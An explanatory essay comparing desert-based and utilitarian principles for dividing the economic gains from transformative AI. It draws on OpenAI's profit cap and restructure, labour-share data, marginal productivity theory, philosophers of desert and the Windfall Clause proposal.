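# Dividing the gains from transformative AI by desert or by the greatest total benefit

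## The two principles and what there is to divide

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet. If somebody does, it will create a great deal of value in profits, cheaper goods and public revenue. Who ought to receive that value is a question of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy about how a society should share benefits and burdens.

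Philosophers give two broad kinds of answer to how gains should be divided. Some hold that each person's proper share depends on what they contributed, earned or suffered, so an unequal division can be perfectly just. They call this desert, the noun form of "deserve". Utilitarians hold that no one has a proper share in advance, and that the right division is whichever produces the greatest total welfare. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person.

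### The gains and the forms they take

The usual definition of transformative AI is AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, began using the term this way in 2016. It later found that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" that businesses talk about. To correct this, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which showed that the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars.

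The definition concerns effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to capabilities, a distinction drawn in *Transformative AI*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the definition leaves unclear what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), quotes the usual definition but uses a stricter one, in which machines do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. The most pessimistic results about wages depend on this stricter definition.

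Growiec and colleagues write the disposable income of a country as a sum of four parts:

income = returns on physical capital + wages + income from AI services + government transfers

The first three count after tax, and the taxes can pay for the fourth. Physical capital includes the chips and robots that run AI, as well as ordinary buildings and equipment. Income from capital and AI counts only to the extent that residents own them, so a country with no AI industry of its own might use AI everywhere and keep little of the proceeds.

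Lower prices are a gain that never appears as anyone's pay or dividends. In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any owner who digs another well earns more. But if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity grows, so the owners' combined income drops and everyone who drinks benefits. Official statistics would miss some of these gains. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* reports Coyle and Poquiz's finding that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

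Sellers don't have to pass their savings on, though. Athey and Morton argue in the same volume that high fixed costs, network effects and advantages in data push the AI industry towards a few dominant firms. Workers in countries that import AI could then lose their jobs and some of their purchasing power, while the providers keep the surplus.

### Why the owners' part may grow

Economists divide national income between labour and capital. Labour's share is the percentage that goes to workers in wages and benefits (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The rest goes to profits, dividends, rents and interest.

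In developed countries, capital's share of income has historically moved between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel use the example of hammers to explain why it has not kept rising as the rich saved more. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is less useful to her than the first two. As owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more, so the inequality that accumulation causes corrects itself. This correction works only while machines need workers to operate them. Once robots and software can do all the work, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

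Growiec and colleagues reach the same result from a production function, Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Output Y depends on physical capital K and on a cognitive input G, which human work H and AI together supply. Capital and the cognitive input complement each other, because machines need someone or something to run them. The split of output between capital and labour depends on whether AI complements human work or can replace it. If AI remains a tool, or takes over some essential tasks and leaves others to people, human work stays scarce, so capital's share settles below one and labour receives the rest. If AI can replace people in every essential task, labour's share tends to zero and capital's to one.

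In the model, AI software's share of income may soar for a while but falls to zero in the long run, because software can spread over all the available hardware, which makes hardware the scarce resource. The lasting fortunes would therefore belong to the owners of chips and robots. Restrepo, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, finds that wages may converge on the computing cost of replicating what workers do, and that labour's share approaches zero even if people keep some economic role. None of these models gives a date, and they produce results for partial automation as well as for the more alarming case. Trammell and Patel allow that labour's share could rise if people remain a bottleneck.

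A high capital share would matter less if everyone owned capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The ability to work is spread much more evenly because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, everyone has exactly one brain.

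Labour's share of the American economy has already been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in the third quarter of 2026 at a preliminary 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a different measure, the share of gross domestic income, Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* gives 49.6 per cent for the same quarter, with domestic corporate profits at a record 13.2 per cent. The decline began in the 1970s, and AI has contributed only recently, if at all. Economists attribute the decline to cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of a few very productive firms. Haver Analytics, a data company, found no AI-driven fall in its own adjusted series up to the first quarter of 2026.

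Workers' pay can also rise while their share of output falls. Since the end of 2000, American output per hour has risen 66 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, 25 per cent (some of the gap comes from using different measures of inflation). Someone who thinks workers deserve pay in proportion to what they produce will think this unfair. A utilitarian will ask whether the money that went elsewhere would have done more good in workers' hands.

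### Desert and its neighbours

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives claims of desert the form "S deserves M in virtue of B," where S is a person, M is some treatment, and B is the desert base, the fact about S that makes S deserving. For example, an engineer (S) deserves a bonus (M) because she worked through the holidays (B).

Most disputes about desert are about its basis, meaning what makes a person deserving. In economic life the usual candidates are contribution (what a person adds to a joint product), effort (how hard she tried, normally at something worth doing) and sacrifice (what she gave up). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes an athlete who gives up a good deal to train for a competition that the organisers cancel at the last minute. She seems to have deserved her chance to compete, although no rule promised it to her.

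These bases can favour different people. In an example by Michael Boylan, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one puzzle maker receives a puzzle that is 80 per cent complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80 per cent. On a common view, the finisher gets the credit and the prize, despite doing a quarter as much work as the other.

Some philosophers would add loss to the list. Feldman describes diners who fall ill because a restaurant served them spoiled food. They deserve compensation, he says, though they did nothing to bring their illness about. Others insist that people can deserve things only on the strength of facts for which they are responsible, and would say that justice may require the compensation without the diners' deserving it. A worker who loses her job to AI is in something like the diners' position: her claim, if she has one,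 rests on what happened to her. (Responsibility also lets in the objection that talent and opportunity are mostly luck.)

Entitlement differs from desert. A person is entitled to something when rules or a valid transfer give it to her, whether or not she deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich grandfather who leaves everything to a vicious grandchild and nothing to the kind one. The vicious grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. Shareholders may likewise be entitled to an AI company's profits under company law, but this does not determine whether they deserve them.

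Merit is closer to desert, and in everyday speech people often use the two words interchangeably. Merit means the qualities and achievements that make a person fit for a reward or a position, and it is one proposed basis for desert. David Miller distinguishes the two by responsibility. On his account, a man can merit admiration for the good looks he was born with, but he does not deserve it, because he is not responsible for them.

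Need and equality are separate reasons for giving someone a share. Suppose an employee works hard, produces a lot, stays loyal and is short of money because of illness in his family. Everybody may agree that he should get a raise but disagree about why. If the reason is the illness, he would have the same claim even on a day when he produced nothing. An equal share depends on even fewer facts about him, since everyone gets the same whatever they have done. Many theorists are pluralists who count desert, need, equality and entitlement all as parts of justice and weigh them differently in different settings.

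Philosophers generally do not accept the good that a treatment would do as a desert base. If punishing an innocent man would have excellent consequences, that is a fact about him, but it does not make him deserve punishment. Likewise, if paying an inventor a million would lead her to invent something useful, that is a reason to pay her, but it does not show that she deserves the million. Most desert theorists also think that desert depends only on the past and the present, whereas a utilitarian cares about the past only so far as it helps to predict what a division will do.

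### The greatest total

The sum-maximising principle is the utilitarian rule in exact form. Suppose that person i already has an amount wᵢ and will receive a share xᵢ of the gains, and let u(w) be the welfare that someone gets from having w. Choose the shares, which must add up to the gains available, so as to make

u(w₁ + x₁) + u(w₂ + x₂) + … + u(wₙ + xₙ)

as large as possible. Nothing in the expression records who did the work.

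The division that produces the greatest total benefit depends on the shape of u. Money has diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra unit adds less welfare the more one already has. A hundred pounds can heat a poor family's home for weeks, while a millionaire may not notice it. Giving a unit to the poorer person therefore adds more to the total. The total is greatest when the marginal utility u′(wᵢ + xᵢ) is the same for everyone who receives anything and no higher for anyone who receives nothing. Economists often use the natural logarithm for u. Its slope at w is 1/w, so an extra unit does half as much good for someone with twice as much.

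Suppose Ana has 100 and Ben has 10. They carry out a project that brings in 90, with Ana doing two thirds of the work and Ben one third. If contribution is the desert base and is measured by the amount of work, Aristotle's rule of proportion says that Ana, who is twice as deserving, should get twice Ben's share, so she receives 60 and he receives 30. An equal split would give them 45 each. Giving Ben all 90 would produce the largest total benefit.

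| Division of the 90 (Ana / Ben) | Ana then has | Ben then has | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution, 60 / 30 | 160 | 40 | 5.075 + 3.689 ≈ 8.76 |
| Equal, 45 / 45 | 145 | 55 | 4.977 + 4.007 ≈ 8.98 |
| Greatest total, 0 / 90 | 100 | 100 | 4.605 + 4.605 ≈ 9.21 |

At the start, a unit adds about 0.1 to Ben's welfare and about 0.01 to Ana's, and each further unit adds more to his than to hers until he also has 100. If the project had brought in 190, Ana would have received 50 and Ben 140, leaving each with 150. The principle equalises what people have at the end, here through very unequal shares. The shares also don't depend on who did the work. If Ana had been the one with 10, she would have received all 90 because she had less, not because she did two thirds of the labour.

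Ana will object that she did most of the work and goes home with nothing. To a utilitarian, this objection matters only as a prediction about whether she will work. The calculation assumed that the project brings in 90 however the partners divide it. Suppose instead that Ana stays at home because she expects nothing, and Ben alone brings in 30. He then has 40, she has 100, and the total is about 8.29, lower than under any division in the table. A utilitarian would therefore pay Ana the smallest amount that keeps her at work. On the desert view, she deserves the 60 even if she would have worked for 5.

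The levelling also depends on Ana and Ben getting the same welfare from the same amount. Without that assumption, a very unequal division can produce the most total welfare. If each extra unit adds a steady 0.05 to Ana's welfare, however rich she is, extra units do more good for Ben only until he has 20. He therefore receives 10, and Ana, who started out ten times richer, receives 80. The worry grows if there are beings who gain far more from resources than any person does.

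Eight cases bring the disagreement down to particulars:

- The companies that build AI, and their investors, may claim to deserve the profits.
- Under a proposed pledge known as the Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.
- Authors ask for payment because developers trained their models on the authors' work.
- A bill on public ownership would give the public a stake in AI companies, an idea close to universal basic capital, in which, as Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, define it, the government gives people income-earning assets of their own.
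- People whose work nobody needs any longer will still need an income, and a universal basic income would pay regular cash to everyone.
- In a thought experiment about who receives a benefit, some philosophers let it add more to the total when the recipient deserves it.
- Artificial minds, if they have any welfare, might have a claim to part of what they produce.
- In experiments, people divide money that they earned and money that came to them by chance, and their choices are evidence of how far ordinary judgement follows desert.

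## Profits for the companies that build AI

In 2019 OpenAI, which now makes ChatGPT, capped how much its investors could earn. In 2025 it removed the cap. The change shifted potentially very large profits from a nonprofit to shareholders, so it is a good case for asking whether the people who build and finance AI deserve what it earns.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and called it "capped-profit". Investors and employees could receive returns up to a ceiling, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the ceiling for the first investors at 100 times what they had put in. It negotiated each ceiling separately and expected lower ones for later investors. In TechCrunch's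 example, a $10 million investment would reach the ceiling only after returning $1 billion.

OpenAI's first round included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm. Microsoft, which later committed $13 billion, was not part of it, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI said that later investors would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

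In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as consider its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. They all hold the same ordinary stock, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that the profit caps are gone. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

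Microsoft still held about 27 per cent of OpenAI on 31 March 2026, according to Om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). On that day OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money buys new shares at that price, the buyers will own about a seventh of the company, and earlier holders who bought nothing will own a smaller percentage than before.

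Whether the nonprofit lost money by accepting the new terms depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Let C be the sum of all the ceilings and V the total the company will ever pay out. Under the old terms, if investors collected first, the nonprofit would get nothing until V reached C, and V − C after that. Under the new terms it gets 0.26V from the first dollar, leaving aside the warrant and any new shares. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. The nonprofit is better off with its shares if the company pays out less than that, but loses 74 cents on each dollar paid out beyond it. The ceilings therefore mattered most if OpenAI built transformative AI.

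In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, writes that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. But Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer quoted in Transformer, thinks the Foundation sold its claim too cheaply and that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the shares.

OpenAI has no profits to divide yet. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's report on its $15 billion funding round (2026). Its investors have so far gained from the rising price of their shares, which depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. In October 2025 Microsoft told its shareholders that it had multiplied its investment in OpenAI roughly tenfold. The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven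 Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* puts each founder's stake in Anthropic, a rival developer, at $27 billion to $29 billion if the company lists at $2 trillion.

Payments like these can be rewards, incentives or prices. Jeffrey Moriarty drew that distinction for wages, and Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, concludes from it that desert governs rewards, efficiency governs incentives and voluntary agreement governs prices. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described the multiple of 100 as "commensurate with the risks", which sounds like a reward for sacrifice, and also as a way to raise money and attract staff, which is an incentive. Whether the risks justified that multiple depends on the odds. If the first investors had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the ceiling and otherwise lost everything, they would on average only get their money back. With a 5 per cent chance, they could expect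 five times their money.

### Paying people what they produce

The best-known argument that high earners deserve their incomes comes from economics. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark argued that a competitive market without friction would pay everyone involved in production the amount of wealth they create. Suppose the going wage is $40 an hour and one more worker would add $50 an hour to a firm's output. The firm and its rivals will keep hiring and bidding up wages until the last worker adds no more than she costs. Since the workers are interchangeable, each then earns what the last one adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. The same reasoning applies to capital.

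For this to be a complete theory of who gets what, the payments have to add up to the output. They do so when production has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles the output. If F(K, L) is the output from capital K and labour L, constant returns mean that

F(tK, tL) = t F(K, L)

for any t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

K·F_K + L·F_L = F(K, L)

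where F_K and F_L are the marginal products of capital and labour. Paying every unit its marginal product uses up the output exactly.

AI development is different. Training a model is very expensive but running another copy costs very little, so output can double with much less than twice the inputs. If multiplying every input by t multiplies output by t to the power 1.2, the same steps show that paying every input its marginal product would take 120 per cent of the output. Somebody then has to receive less than their marginal product, and Clark's theory doesn't determine who.

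Gregory Mankiw, an economist at Harvard, used Clark's idea to defend the very rich in *Defending the One Percent* (2013). He imagines a perfectly equal society in which an entrepreneur invents something that everybody wants. People buy it willingly and are better off, and the entrepreneur becomes much richer than everyone else. Mankiw sees no injustice in this. Under his "just deserts" view, people should be paid in line with what they contribute, and the government should address problems such as pollution and the provision of public goods. He accepts that the argument depends on high incomes reflecting high productivity rather than some imperfection in the market. An AI founder whose product makes millions of people better off would fit his example.

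Most of OpenAI's owners are investors, though, and they contributed money. Milton Friedman's version of the principle covers them because it counts what a person's property produces: "To each according to what he and the instruments he owns produces." On this principle, people who own nothing would deserve nothing once machines did every job, however hard they would have been willing to work.

### How much one company adds

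A company's marginal contribution is how much smaller output would be without it. For an AI company, this depends heavily on who else is building AI.

Suppose that two labs are working on a system that would bring gains of $3 trillion a year, and that either would have finished it on the same day without the other. Without the first lab, the world still gains $3 trillion a year. The same is true without the second. Each lab's marginal contribution is zero, although between them they made something enormously valuable. Now suppose that only one company can make the chips and only one other company can design the model. Without either of them there is no system, so each contributes the whole $3 trillion. Their contributions add up to $6 trillion a year, which is twice what there is to share. (Economists can force the contributions to add up with the Shapley value, an average of what each party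 adds over all the orders in which they might join.)

In practice, some labs are usually ahead of others. If the leader is four months ahead and its rivals would have built the same system, then without the leader the world would have waited four months longer and lost a third of a year's gains, or $1 trillion. That is the leader's contribution, however much it earns. It would earn that amount in 20 months at $600 billion a year, or in almost 17 years at $60 billion a year.

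The four-month figure is a guess about what would have happened without the leading lab, and it could be too high or too low. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, defines a worker's contribution as the difference between what happens when she works and what would have happened if she had not and other workers had adjusted. That adjustment matters a lot for AI. If the leading lab had never existed, many of its engineers would have worked for its rivals, and the delay might have been one month, worth $250 billion. But rivals also learn from a leader's published research, so without that research the delay might have been a year. And if the leader gained its four months by skipping safety tests, arriving first might have done more harm than good.

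In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the social value of new technology in American business between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Innovators seem to receive far less than they contribute, but this supports Mankiw less than it first appears to. Nordhaus compared profits with the whole value of new technology, including the part that the world would have had a little later anyway. In the example above, if the leading lab kept 2 per cent of the $3 trillion, it would receive $60 billion a year and be overpaid after almost 17 years. If it kept 20 per cent, it would be overpaid in less than two. The 2 per cent figure is an average over half a century of ordinary inventions, so we can't use it to tell which share will be nearer the truth for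 AI. Some economists expect the industry to have high fixed costs and a few dominant firms, which would push the share above 2 per cent.

### Whether desert depends on other people

A lab's contribution shrinks when a rival catches up, even if the lab does nothing differently. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks facts of this sort make desert unsuitable for questions of economic justice. He argues that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. This makes desert suitable for criminal punishment, but an economic share depends on everyone else, because what each of us can contribute depends on what others contribute. The value of a talent also depends on how many people have it and what others want, and paying one person more affects what others can have.

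Hurka, in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, accepts these facts but rejects the conclusion. If contribution means the difference a person makes given what everybody else is doing, other people are already part of the calculation. He thinks economic desert is entirely comparative. If people in a poor country and a rich one do the same work, divide income in the same proportions and are equally happy, Hurka sees no difference in desert between the two countries. He also points to professional sport, where players who were content with their salaries demand a raise as soon as an equally good player gets one.

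If Hurka is right, whether an AI founder deserves their income depends on its ratio to other people's incomes, not on the sum itself. He makes desert depend on contribution multiplied by effort. Someone who works hard at counting blades of grass deserves no income for it because she contributes nothing, and someone whose skin happens to give off a pleasant scent deserves none because he does it without any effort.

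A founder who ends up with $28 billion gets 14,000 times as much as a worker who earns $2 million over her whole career. He can't have worked 14,000 times as hard. If he worked three times as hard, which is a generous assumption, his contribution must have been about 4,700 times hers to justify the ratio. If her contribution was worth what she earned, his would have to be worth about $9 billion. That is less than 1 per cent of the trillion dollars that his lab added by being four months ahead, so the ratio might be just. But if the rivals were only a week behind, the lab added about $58 billion, and seven founders with claims like his would need to have contributed about $65 billion between them.

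This calculation measures contributions in money, which Hurka warns against. If a masseur's contribution is measured only by what his client pays, then the claim that the market pays people what they contribute is circular. Hurka therefore measures contribution by how far a person's work satisfies other people's preferences. By that measure, market pay can differ from what people deserve, since markets pay more for satisfying the wishes of the rich. A company may earn more from an AI model that saves a banker an hour than from one that helps a poor patient find the right treatment.

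### What machines contribute

Marginal products raise another problem when most of the work happens inside computers. Ellerman (2025) argues in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* that things cannot contribute in any sense that matters to justice. He points out that nobody at a murder trial divides responsibility between the murderer and the gun, although the killing needed both. Likewise, a chip helps to cause the output, but only people can be responsible for it.

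Ellerman also objects that marginal products misdescribe how firms work. One legal party owns the whole product and owes all the costs, rather than workers and machine owners each owning a share. Employees collect their wages even if an accident means that nothing gets made. An extra hour of work also uses up other inputs, so it doesn't produce anything by itself. At an AI lab, another researcher can do little without more computing time, which uses more electricity. Ellerman concludes that the people who work in a firm should jointly own what they make and owe what they use up. At OpenAI, the staff would then own the models, and the investors would become something like lenders.

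An investor could reply that she is a person too, and that risking her money was a responsible act. Ellerman's argument is strong against someone who claims the profits because her chips did the work, but weaker against someone who claims them because she took a risk when others would not. His own answer becomes difficult to apply if AI systems end up doing nearly everything, because the few people left in the firm would own the whole product after doing very little of the work.

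### Luck

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people do not deserve their natural talents or the families they are born into. If he is right, it seems they do not deserve the extra income that those talents and families bring them either. This luck objection applies easily to AI fortunes, because many of the founders had rare mathematical gifts, good schooling and a job in the right field in the years when the money arrived.

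In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), Thomas Mulligan argues that people deserve jobs and incomes on their merits. He agrees that luck undermines desert but thinks a proper meritocracy would contain much less luck, because real equality of opportunity would remove the advantages of a wealthy family. He also argues that innate talent is not a matter of luck. Anyone who came from a different sperm and egg would not have been you, so you could not have had different innate gifts, and he holds that something that could not have been otherwise is not luck.

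Even if we grant him all of this, luck still plays a large part. People who are good at training neural networks did not choose to live at a time when that skill is in demand. In 1950 the same gifts would have earned them much less. They also benefit from powerful graphics chips, which engineers first developed for video games, and from having skills that few others have. Besides, most people who press the objection care about responsibility, and nobody is responsible for the egg they came from, whether or not we call that luck.

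Hurka, by contrast, accepts that luck affects what people deserve. Two people shoot at their victims, and one of them misses. The law punishes the one who hit for murder and the other for an attempt, although the difference may have been a gust of wind. If luck can add years to a deserved prison sentence, Hurka asks, why can't it add to a deserved income? He also makes choice a condition of economic desert. A person's talents help nobody unless she decides to use them, so he thinks she can deserve a reward for the whole contribution. Someone who finds it unfair to punish the two shooters differently won't be convinced by the argument about luck, and will find an AI founder's fortune unfair as well.

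### Earned income and rent

Mulligan also thinks part of the fortune is undeserved, because nobody deserves economic rent, which is income above what it takes to bring a person or resource into use. If an engineer would do her job for $300,000 but receives $10 million because three companies are competing to hire her, $9.7 million is rent. Most of a star musician's income is also rent if she is slightly better than the next musician but earns many times as much. Mulligan would tax rents away and let people keep what they earn by contributing.

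The investors who accepted OpenAI's cap in 2019 show how this could work for companies. They invested knowing they could get back at most 100 times their money, so that was enough to attract them. Anything the 2025 deal lets them earn above that cap is rent.

It is harder to say how much of a later investor's return is rent, because the answer depends on whether we look at one company or the whole industry. OpenAI says its new structure lets it raise capital and keep talented staff. Someone with a billion dollars to invest in 2026 can put it into a rival that has no cap, so OpenAI has to offer terms that are about as good. But much of what she could earn at the rival may also be rent. If every company had a cap, investors might provide the same money for a much smaller return.

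Risk also complicates the calculation. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups, nine of them fail, and she would invest only if she expected to double her money overall. The tenth has to return $200 million, or 20 times her stake in it. She would have kept her money without the prospect of that return, even though it looks like a huge windfall when the nine failures are ignored. If the tenth returns $1 billion instead, $800 million of it is rent. Applying Mulligan's distinction requires numbers like these, which are hard to establish for real investors because they have an incentive to exaggerate the return they required.

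### Prices and entitlements

Napoletano doubts that anybody can deserve a wage, whatever the amount. A wage is always what an employer gives in exchange for labour, whether or not it is also a reward or an incentive. If people can deserve what they get in that exchange, it is hard to see why they can't deserve what they get in other exchanges. Yet we don't normally say that a customer deserves the seeds she buys at a garden shop. If the shopkeeper takes her money and keeps the seeds, he has cheated her, and we can explain why that is wrong without mentioning desert.

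Napoletano then imagines a wealthy worker with several good job offers who, for reasons of his own, picks one that pays less than he deserves. His pay does not seem unjust, but someone who thinks that just pay is deserved pay would have to say that it is. They can't reply that the worker waived what he deserves, because desert is not a right that someone can give up, just as a criminal can't waive his deserved punishment. Napoletano thinks that workers' dignity explains why some wages are unjust better than desert does.

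His argument is about wages, but it seems even stronger for shares. A defender of deserved wages can say that a job is special because it takes up a large part of a person's life, whereas buying shares takes little time. If the gardener doesn't deserve her seeds, it is odd to say that a fund deserves a hundredfold return on stock that it bought in the same way.

If Robert Nozick is right, shareholders may not need to deserve their profits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a person is entitled to whatever she acquired justly or received by a just transfer from somebody entitled to it, and that past injustices call for rectification. In his famous example, a million people each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000 more than anyone else. Nozick held that Chamberlain is entitled to the money because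 they gave it to him freely. He also pointed out that no theory of contribution could justify gifts and bequests. Any rule that shares must match contribution would have to keep interfering with what people freely do with their money.

Under Nozick's theory, who is entitled to OpenAI's profits depends on what people agreed to. Customers choose to pay for ChatGPT and investors choose to buy shares, so shareholders are entitled to the profits on the terms they accepted. In 2019 investors agreed that everything above the caps on their returns belonged to the nonprofit, so they had no entitlement to that money, however well the investment did. If they are entitled to it now, it is because the nonprofit validly gave up its claim in 2025.

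OpenAI says that the Foundation's directors took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously, and that the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It also says that all but one of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Chamberlain's fans paid with their own money, but the directors were disposing of a claim they held for the benefit of humanity, so a follower of Nozick should take Mowshowitz's complaint about the price seriously.

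### Profits as incentives

A utilitarian would pay an AI company for the same reason she would pay Ana, to keep the work going. To her, profits are worth paying only to the extent that the prospect of them leads people to build useful things sooner or better.

Utilitarian and desert-based views give different answers when the sums get large. If welfare is again measured by the logarithm of wealth, a founder who has $1 billion and receives another $27 billion gains ln 28, or about 3.3. The same $27 billion would give $1,000 each to 27 million people. If each of them has $10,000, each gains ln 1.1, or about 0.095, and together they gain about 2.6 million. A utilitarian would therefore give the money to the 27 million unless the founder's extra $27 billion brought forward some enormous benefit. A desert theorist would say that a founder who contributed enough to deserve the money should receive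 it even if it would do a hundred times more good elsewhere.

Utilitarians may be tempted to take the profits once an AI system exists, since doing so cannot stop anyone from having built it, but the next investors will see this and decline to invest. A cap announced in advance largely avoids this problem. OpenAI's first investors knew their returns were capped and invested anyway, and they still stood to gain from every improvement until they reached the cap.

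A utilitarian would ask what removing the cap achieved. OpenAI could raise more money without it, and if the money brings cures and cheap services closer, many people gain. Nordhaus's estimate helps the case for removing the cap, because companies that keep 2 per cent of the benefit have little reason to start projects that would be worth far more to everyone than they cost. That is a reason to reward innovation more generously or to pay for research publicly. But it is hard to argue that AI is short of money. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. More money is also good only if faster progress is good. In 2019 OpenAI's own leaders worried about rapid change and a competitive race, and they were willing to merge with another organisation to avoid such a race, even if investors got nothing.

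Utilitarians also care how the recipients use the profits. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or about 0.025 per cent of that value, though it has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their holdings, but the pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's filing.

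## The Windfall Clause and the largest total benefit

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give humanity part of any enormous profits they later make. They would sign while such profits were still a remote possibility, so that a founder who promised to give away a fortune would be legally bound to do so even if she changed her mind once she had it. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the proposal for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford.

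### The trigger and the brackets

O'Keefe and colleagues call a firm's annual pre-tax profit a windfall when it reaches about 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They found no firm that had ever earned so much. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was above 0.1 per cent. The threshold is a share of output because a profit that looks extraordinary now could look ordinary in an economy that AI had made many times larger.

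The payments work like income tax, with each rate applying only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. The authors offer these rates as an illustration and expect others to improve on them:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Part of the slice that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
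| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

A firm whose profit is 10 per cent of world output owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent on the rest. It therefore gives away 0.009 plus 1.8, or 1.809 per cent of world output, which is about 18 per cent of its profit. If the world produces $100 trillion a year, the firm earns $10 trillion and pays about $1.8 trillion, or $226 for each of eight billion people. Its owners keep nearly $8.2 trillion before tax.

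The money would go to a separate organisation, which would be a party to the contract and could sue the firm if it didn't pay.

A company might sign because the promise costs it very little at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million, only 60 per cent more than the most generous American company gave to charity in 2015. In return the firm might win goodwill from customers, staff and governments. They think American directors could lawfully sign for the same reason that they can grant share options, which cost a company little when granted and may later be worth billions. But the expected cost rises as the windfall comes closer, so a company that expects to win has the least reason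 to sign.

### What companies have promised

Judging by public announcements, no AI company had signed a Windfall Clause by late November 2026. Anthropic has come closest. In October it committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The commitment needed stockholders' approval. It was still a plan when the company's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). With the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' gifts, roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares would serve public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

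Whoever owns a fifth of a company's shares has a claim to a fifth of anything it pays out, starting with the first dollar. On paper, Anthropic's promises are therefore more generous than the illustrative Clause until the company's profit reaches about 10.6 per cent of world output. But they are much easier to break, because the founders' pledges are not legally binding, the board can decline to add shares, and Anthropic itself owns the fund.

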